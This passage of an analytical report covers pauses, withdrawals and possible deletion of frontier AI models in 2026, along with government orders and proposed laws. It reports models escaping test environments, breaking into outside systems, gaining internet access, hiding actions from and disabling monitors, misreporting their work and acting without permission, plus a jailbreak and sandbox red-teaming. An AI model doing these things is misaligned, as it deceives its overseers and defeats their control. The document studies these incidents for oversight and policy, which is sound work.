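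OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm the facts rigorously, say publicly what it is doing, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions should prevent a race all the way to the bottom, but they allow the least careful company in the field to set the level of protection that OpenAI has to exceed. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little once another has released a model with the same dangers. That is often true, but it would excuse nearly every company from stopping in a close race.

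The framework still had some effect. OpenAI announced on its own initiative that its next product might be critically dangerous, and it delayed some of the work as a result. But the framework left the decision to the company, which people generally hope a promise made in advance will prevent.

### Holding back a finished model

The longest voluntary delay of 2026 was to a model's release, not its training. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June. It limited access to its cyber defence partners until it had stronger safeguards against the models' use for hacking. It evidently kept developing models during the delay, since the one it released in June was a successor to the one it had shown in April.

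In October, Amodei answered a critic on X with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He was defending his company and had reason to stress its sacrifices. Still, four months is a long time to withhold the best model in the field from customers, and Anthropic set its own condition for ending the delay. It is less certain whether Anthropic met that condition, because the US government ordered the new model offline within days of its release.

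The same article cites Anthropic as saying that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the ability. Withholding Mythos indefinitely might therefore have kept such skills rare for about eight months, or somewhat longer if GLM's developers had learned from the models that Anthropic released. Eight months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but if a company withholds a model for years, its rivals will offer similar capabilities for most of that time.

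OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, had a different cause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted by Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new version was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

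OpenAI stopped only the launch of one version. It kept the base model, the product of pretraining, and hoped to build later GPT-6 models by training it further. The predecessor was less than a month old and stayed on sale, so customers lost little. Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

He was probably right, which makes the case weaker evidence of restraint than the headlines suggested. A model that misleads its users about its work is a bad product, and any competent company would hesitate to sell it. Mythos was a very good product that was dangerous in the wrong hands, so withholding it is better evidence that a company will give up revenue for safety. Still, the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra found the fault, and the company listened to them even though it was under pressure from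 a strong competitor that month.

### Stopping the training

A pause in training has a larger effect than a delayed release because it holds up the next model as well as the current one. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training in the summer of 2026 after models under test had broken into outside systems.

OpenAI described its measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this part of post-training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and it then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. The largest planned reinforcement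 learning run was still on hold in mid-August, and OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before going ahead.

The company's account mentions "great cost and delays" to research without giving a sum. It does say that the new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. This extra computing continues after the pause ends, as does a procedure for much smaller halts. If the system raises a highest-priority alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

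Around the beginning of September, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company built a tool to block a model's attempts to escape from a test and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, though there is no sign that they planned this. If the pauses did overlap, neither company lost ground to the other during that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

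OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet during training, which the company's safety case had assumed was impossible. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any operation in which they used tools. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. The pause did not affect products already on sale.

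The testing mostly involved having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for shutting models down. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but abandoned the model that had caused the pause. According to ANI, the company concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

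OpenAI had thus set its own condition and judged for itself that it had met it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The repairs may well have been sound, but no outsider had to agree before OpenAI resumed training its most capable models.

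Anthropic's delay in pretraining, announced on 30 November, differed from the other interruptions to training because no accident prompted it. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve security and the reliability of its models' behaviour. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted one model's use inside the company during testing. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had new models to sell during the delay.

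By the time of the announcement, the delay had helped the company move more people to security work and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's in September, when there was a specific gap to close, and only Anthropic can say whether it has been met.

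A new model must now wait 14 days before it helps to build stronger ones. Everything else continues in the meantime, including the staff's own work and older models' help with research. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it influences its successors, which matters more as AI does more of the research.

### What a rival gains in the meantime

The usual objection to such pauses is that competitors use the time to get ahead, and METR's research makes it possible to estimate by how much. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time, using mostly software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up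 to 27 hours.

If one company stops for *t* months while a rival stays on this trend, the rival's horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). Eleven days are about 0.36 months, a tenth of the 3.6-month doubling time, so the rival's horizon grows by about 7 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the longer stops, starting from a model with a horizon of 27 hours.

| Stop | Length | Rival's gain on trend | 27 hours becomes about |
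|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 7% | 29 hours |
| OpenAI's pause in the summer | 2 weeks | 9% | 30 hours |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 6 weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | 4 months | 116% | 58 hours |

If a rival's horizon grew by 7 per cent during an eleven-day pause, the gain would be hard to detect in tests of this kind, and few customers would notice it. A rival that more than doubles its horizon during a four-month pause has something close to a new generation of model. The competitive harm from a pause therefore grows faster than its length, so a four-month pause, which is eleven times as long as an eleven-day one, does more than eleven times the harm.

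These figures are more useful for comparing pauses than for predicting what any company lost. They assume that a company makes no progress during a pause, and none of the pauses came close to that. OpenAI continued smaller runs in the summer, and Anthropic continued research in the autumn. The hold on Mythos did not stop training, so 116 per cent measures how far a competitor's products might have improved while Anthropic's best model was off the market, not how far Anthropic's own research fell behind. The 14-day wait has an even smaller effect. It can delay each generation of models by at most two weeks, and in practice by less, because the older models keep working.

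Competitors' progress may also depend on the company that pauses. Some learn from the leader's products, by distillation or by seeing what is possible, and they will have less to learn from if the leader stops releasing models. In that case, the table overstates their gain.

It could also understate the gain because, if recursive self-improvement makes a lead grow, a company that falls six weeks behind may end up even further behind. An outside review by METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

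The time horizon also does not measure most of what a pause is meant to improve, such as a model's honesty or the security of its weights, and it does not reflect the 18,000 repairs at Anthropic. Nor does it measure the financial effects of a pause. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, since share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is weak evidence against the view that investors will punish any company that slows down.

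### How long one company can wait

Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial concession. By his account, the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week standstill uses up almost half of that lead, compared with between a ninth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. American competitors are therefore the main limit on a pause by a single company, although the public argument about pausing is mostly about China.

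The waiting period gives a rough idea of how much this competition matters. Amodei recommends that a new model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors, but for Anthropic alone he chose 14. Reuters interprets the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on the company to keep pace. Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and that he may lengthen it, so the 14 days could also be a cautious trial. But the simplest explanation is that competition keeps a company acting alone from being as cautious as it would like every company to be.

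The pauses of 2026 showed that companies can interrupt the training of their best models at short notice and resume later, apparently without lasting damage to the business. That refutes one version of the claim that stopping is impractical. According to The Next Web, the July employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued that no single company was in a position to slow down on its own, but two companies were able to do so for a few weeks at a time.

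Unlike a short pause, a year-long halt by one company would leave it behind the frontier, because on METR's trend a rival's horizon grows about tenfold in that time. The company's restraint would then no longer have much influence on how others build the most dangerous models. The short pauses also had a manageable task to finish. OpenAI had to close a gap in its network and look for others, and engineers know roughly how to do that and how long it takes. A halt until researchers can control a superintelligence would depend on a discovery that nobody can put a date on.

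Amodei promised to stop if he no longer believed that AI can be built safely. Nothing in 2026 tested that promise, because the company expected each of its delays to end with safer models and a return to work. If he did lose that belief, the written policy would be of limited help to him, because it stops requiring a delay once the company has lost its lead.

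## When a government orders a model withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company wanted to keep selling. Unlike a company that pauses its own work, Anthropic could not decide when to resume. The government had never before restricted a frontier model in this way. No US law gave the government a power designed for this, so it used export rules.

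### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities it shares with Mythos 5. Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic.

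According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

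On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Both models were still online when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. a legal order arrived in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

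The letter required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models to another country or to any "foreign person", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

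A company that already checked its customers' passports could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model withdrawn for everybody, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. That is plausible, since officials had asked for a full withdrawal earlier that day. But the method relied on a gap in Anthropic's records, which other companies can close in their own.

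### Nineteen days offline

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, having been on sale for three days and offline for nineteen.

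To get it back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

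The episode showed that a government can end public use of a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own and its partners' servers and obeys the order. Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Nobody has tested what would happen if a company refused, and the method would not work on an open-weight model that people already run on their own machines.

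The order cut off access to the model but left its weights intact. Anthropic kept them, so it could restore the service within a day of getting permission. Its older models stayed on sale, as did competitors' models, some of which security experts thought could do much the same things. The events of June 2026 are therefore evidence that a government can have a model withdrawn, which is easier than having it destroyed.

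The cost of the withdrawal is hard to estimate. Anthropic listed it as a business risk in its share sale prospectus and warned of "significant reputational harm" from similar orders, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for lost revenue. A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated the effect on the share sale. After the controls ended, the pessimistic forecast for the company's value recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while the central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. By this estimate, the ban mainly reduced what the company would be worth in a bad outcome. The central forecast for the sale date also moved a few weeks earlier, from December into November.

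The order also harmed others. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws, and customers in allied countries learned that the US government could cut off a service they relied on without consulting their governments. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, who expected the order to push Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home.

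### Whether the jailbreak justified it

David Sacks gave the government's version on X that weekend. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him accusing the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

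Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The two accounts can both be true, though Krikorian writes that they cannot. A company might well refuse to withdraw its best product within 90 minutes over a jailbreak it thought trivial.

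Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. The government has not published any findings of its own.

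The government also had worries that did not depend on this jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so it could make sure the government's own security was ready. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China would obtain the model or copy it by distillation. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, among them a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

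These are better reasons for caution than the jailbreak. But a classifier that blocks one technique would not have addressed them, and the government lifted the controls once it had the classifier and promises of cooperation. Either officials gave the jailbreak more weight than the evidence warranted, or they wanted the cooperation and used the jailbreak to get it.

A third explanation is that the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of them, including for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Kahn quotes Dean Ball as saying he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher,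 said a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing unit. Anthropic says researchers from that unit tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had supposedly made the order necessary, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

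Krikorian objects mainly to the procedure. The order came with no published threshold, no technical finding, no way to contest it and no independent review. His objection holds even if the order was wise, because without written reasons nobody outside the government can tell a careful decision from a spiteful one.

### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, the government got a similar result by request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

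OpenAI agreed, though it wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It sent technical experts to Washington while the Commerce Department's unit tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request broke, which was about as long a delay as Altman had hoped for.

A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June, in which Trump had set up voluntary testing and ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

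The official was technically right, but OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's best models were still under export controls. Kessler later told Congress that companies which avoid the voluntary route now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. This pressure may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already been discussing the release with officials before the June order. Still, companies treat a voluntary request differently once they have seen what can happen to one that refuses.

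The request also caused less practical disruption than the order, because customers don't rely on a model they have never had, and the developer can plan for the delay. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous model therefore does less damage by acting before release, but it can do so only if it knows what companies have built. The executive order lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release but doesn't require them to.

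### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

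The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including China and Russia. It did not say which of these uses the models made possible, or why the rule would apply to a user in Britain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic problem that the letter can cover foreigners inside the United States only if Anthropic "released" its technology to them. A person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

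The government's best reply would be that a model's answers give away part of the technology, because a rival can train a copy on them (distillation). The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an expert can, with a lot of work, use the code a computer runs (object code) to reconstruct the code a programmer wrote (source code). The rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though it can reveal the source code, so it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers count as one.

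Handing over the weights, however, probably is a release. Export law therefore works fairly well for keeping a model's weights from foreigners but poorly for closing a service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

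### Powers written for the purpose

Amodei asked for a power of this kind on 10 June, writing that if frontier models do not meet high safety standards, their release "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. When the government used such a power against Anthropic on 12 June, the company objected that the government had acted without a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The European Union already has a statute that sets out such a process, and members of Congress proposed two American ones in July.

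| | June 2026 letter | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | US Commerce Department | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| On what finding | Risk of military-intelligence use abroad | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already happened |
| How fast, and for how long | At once, until further notice | No fixed timetable | At once if necessary; 45 days, then 90 at a time | At once; no fixed limit |
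| Appeal | No independent review beforehand | EU courts | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Unreleased models | Only as regards foreigners' access | Generally not | Yes, including training and internal use | Apparently not |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Commission able to use these powers since August 2026 | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

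Of the three statutory powers, only the European one exists today. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that does not comply. It may talk to the company first, which makes the procedure fairer than Lutnick's letter and probably slower. The Act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. A withdrawal would apply only in Europe, whereas the American letter led to a withdrawal worldwide.

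The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would reach further into a company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to state the grounds for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. Companies would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would supply nearly everything Krikorian found missing in June.

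*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the emergency power applies only when there is "catastrophic risk", which the bill sets at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This bar is lower than it sounds, because the secretary would need to find only a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, and the figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A model with Mythos's hacking abilities and weak safeguards could meet it. The June jailbreak probably would not have, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not otherwise publicly available.

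The June case shows two weaknesses in the bill. First, a provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, so a company might win its case after the damage was done. Second, the bill would be the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter was based on foreign military use, so a government might argue that it could still send such letters privately. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

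In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would cover more than emergencies. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. A speed limit on AI that builds better AI would have to apply to a company's internal use of a model, perhaps long before anyone else can use it. The proposal is still an early outline and lacks the findings, deadlines and appeals that a court would need.

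Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. In August, Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the bill was urgent because closed models were already breaking into other companies' systems without authorisation.

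The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fits that argument badly. Its emergency power requires an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-ins of that summer began in tests. The government could argue that a test stops being controlled once the model gets out, but a company would certainly dispute that. The bill also applies to companies that offer the technology to others, so it seems not to cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory. It would not have permitted the June order either, because nobody claimed that Fable 5 had yet caused an incident.

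The bill is severe where it does apply. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its operation, which investigators would need in order to find out what had gone wrong, so it could not respond to a disaster by immediately destroying the model that caused it.

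## Destroying a model's weights

No developer has announced that it destroyed a frontier model for being dangerous. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, after a research model it was testing broke into outside systems. The company locked the model's weights away but did not delete them, and it had trouble finding every copy.

### The model OpenAI locked away

OpenAI calls the model Internal Model 1. It was a prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to persist with difficult tasks and cooperate with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and the company never meant to sell it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, so that researchers could no longer use it.

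A technical report that OpenAI published in August describes the steps. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights and reported shutting down every job that used the model's family. On 25 July, the company stopped training and running the model and any models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints (saved versions) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began replacing the encryption keys.

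None of these steps destroys a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes the weights as quarantined, and the company has not announced their deletion since. The model could return to use, because the technical report says that OpenAI decides job by job which models it may switch back on and under what restrictions. OpenAI withdrew the model from its own staff, but the model almost certainly still exists.

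On 29 July, the day after the public announcement, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use. Conditions for a complete search had been very favorable because OpenAI had never released the model, few people had worked with it, and the company had known for nine days that its models were behind the break-in. A developer trying to delete a model it had sold for months would have to search many more places, some of them belonging to other companies.

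### Finding every copy

To delete a model, its owner has to list the copies, decide which derived models count, erase all of them, and then satisfy somebody else that nothing is left. For a commercial model the list might look like this:

| Possible copy | Who controls it | How to check that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The developer | Storage records, or proof that the encryption key no longer exists |
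| Snapshots from training | The developer's research teams | Records of each training run, compared with what is in storage |
| Backups | The developer or a storage contractor | Backup schedules and expiry records |
| Working copies in the cloud | Partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft | A sworn statement from the partner, and an audit |
| Copies on a government's or customer's own machines | The agency or the customer | Inspection, which secrecy may prevent |
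| Stolen copies | Unknown | Indirect signs only |

Erasing a known copy is easy. The owner can overwrite the file, shred the drive or, if the file is encrypted, destroy the key. Destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups that nobody has found. It doesn't affect decrypted copies, which chips need to run the model. Replacing the keys, as OpenAI began to do, keeps people who hold an old key from opening the newly encrypted files, but anyone who copied an old file along with its key can still open it.

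Deciding which derived models count is a matter of judgement. A developer can derive a model through further training or distillation, or by training an entirely new model on text the original wrote. Even a model that is never sold can be used this way. After July, OpenAI planned to extend its alignment tests to unreleased models used as teachers for distillation.

A deletion order covering only models built directly on the same weights would miss a distilled copy with most of the original's abilities, while an order covering every relative could destroy products that nobody considers dangerous. For example, a second research model involved in the July events came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but had different post-training. An order against that whole family would have destroyed the company's next flagship product. Testing each descendant for the dangerous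 ability and deleting those that have it would be fairer, but testing takes time and can miss an ability that is there.

### Proving that no copy is left

Even if an inspector watches an engineer wipe a drive, nobody can rule out a copy elsewhere. The owner can only show that one is unlikely.

Some of the best evidence about whether anyone has copied a model comes from the size of its file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and fits on one ordinary drive. Transferring it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving monitoring staff that long to notice. Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic for this reason in 2025. If complete records show that less data left the servers than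 even a compressed copy would need, nobody took the model over the network. An employee could still have carried it out on a drive, so the owner also needs records of who had physical access.

Access logs show who opened the files and when, but they are only as reliable as the system that writes them, which is a particular problem when the model itself may have opened them. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Logs that a model can't tamper with, such as those kept by a separate company or on hardware that cannot overwrite old entries, would be better evidence.

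Chip records can help find a running copy of a model. The 2-terabyte model in the example would take up roughly all the memory of a server with eight high-end AI chips. A reader of the Substack essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that anyone who owned that much memory would probably notice a stranger using it. But a thief could avoid this by using his own chips, and chip records don't help find a copy that is stored on a drive and not running.

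The essay demands that OpenAI give independent experts as much evidence as possible that no model copied itself to someone else's computer in July. The writer thinks it unlikely that one did but wants the same demand made after every escape. A reader proposed in a comment that legislators make outside access to the logs a condition of operating at this scale. Both ideas seem reasonable, since the company has an obvious interest in concluding that nothing got out. The essay also notes that other safety-critical industries must show failure rates of around one in a million.

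A short calculation shows how far a search for copies is from that standard. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an unknown copy exists, and let *d* be the chance that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If there is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden copy exists, and a search would find such a copy 90 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million would require a search that misses no more than about one hidden copy in 50,000. OpenAI's first sweep missed a checkpoint that was running on its own machines. A second search helps a good deal if it uses a different method, but much less if it relies on the same logs, because it will tend to miss the same copies.

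Deleting the known copies of a model is still useful, even if a small chance remains that another copy exists. Thieves know where to look for the known copies, and a future manager might decide to switch one back on. Deletion removes those risks, but no inspection can make a government certain that the model is gone.

### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model knows from the start that other copies exist, but has no list of who holds them and cannot shut them down remotely. People can run the model without an internet connection, rename it, compress it and train it further.

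In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the files and posted them elsewhere. A year earlier, Meta had given the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but somebody put them on a public file-sharing network about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the model remained easy to find.

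Takedowns can still help by making a model harder to find, since most people will not go to much trouble to get an old model when newer ones are free. The largest open-weight models also need more hardware than most people own. But neither obstacle would seriously hinder a determined group with money, which is the kind of user a deletion order would be meant to stop. A developer that wants to be able to delete a model later must therefore make that decision before releasing its weights.

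### Models that regulators ordered destroyed

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete AI models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their gains. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, cited by the law firm Mintz (2024), said that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it built with them.

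The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The company had to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data (quoted in Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). It had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so the order probably destroyed little that anyone was still using.

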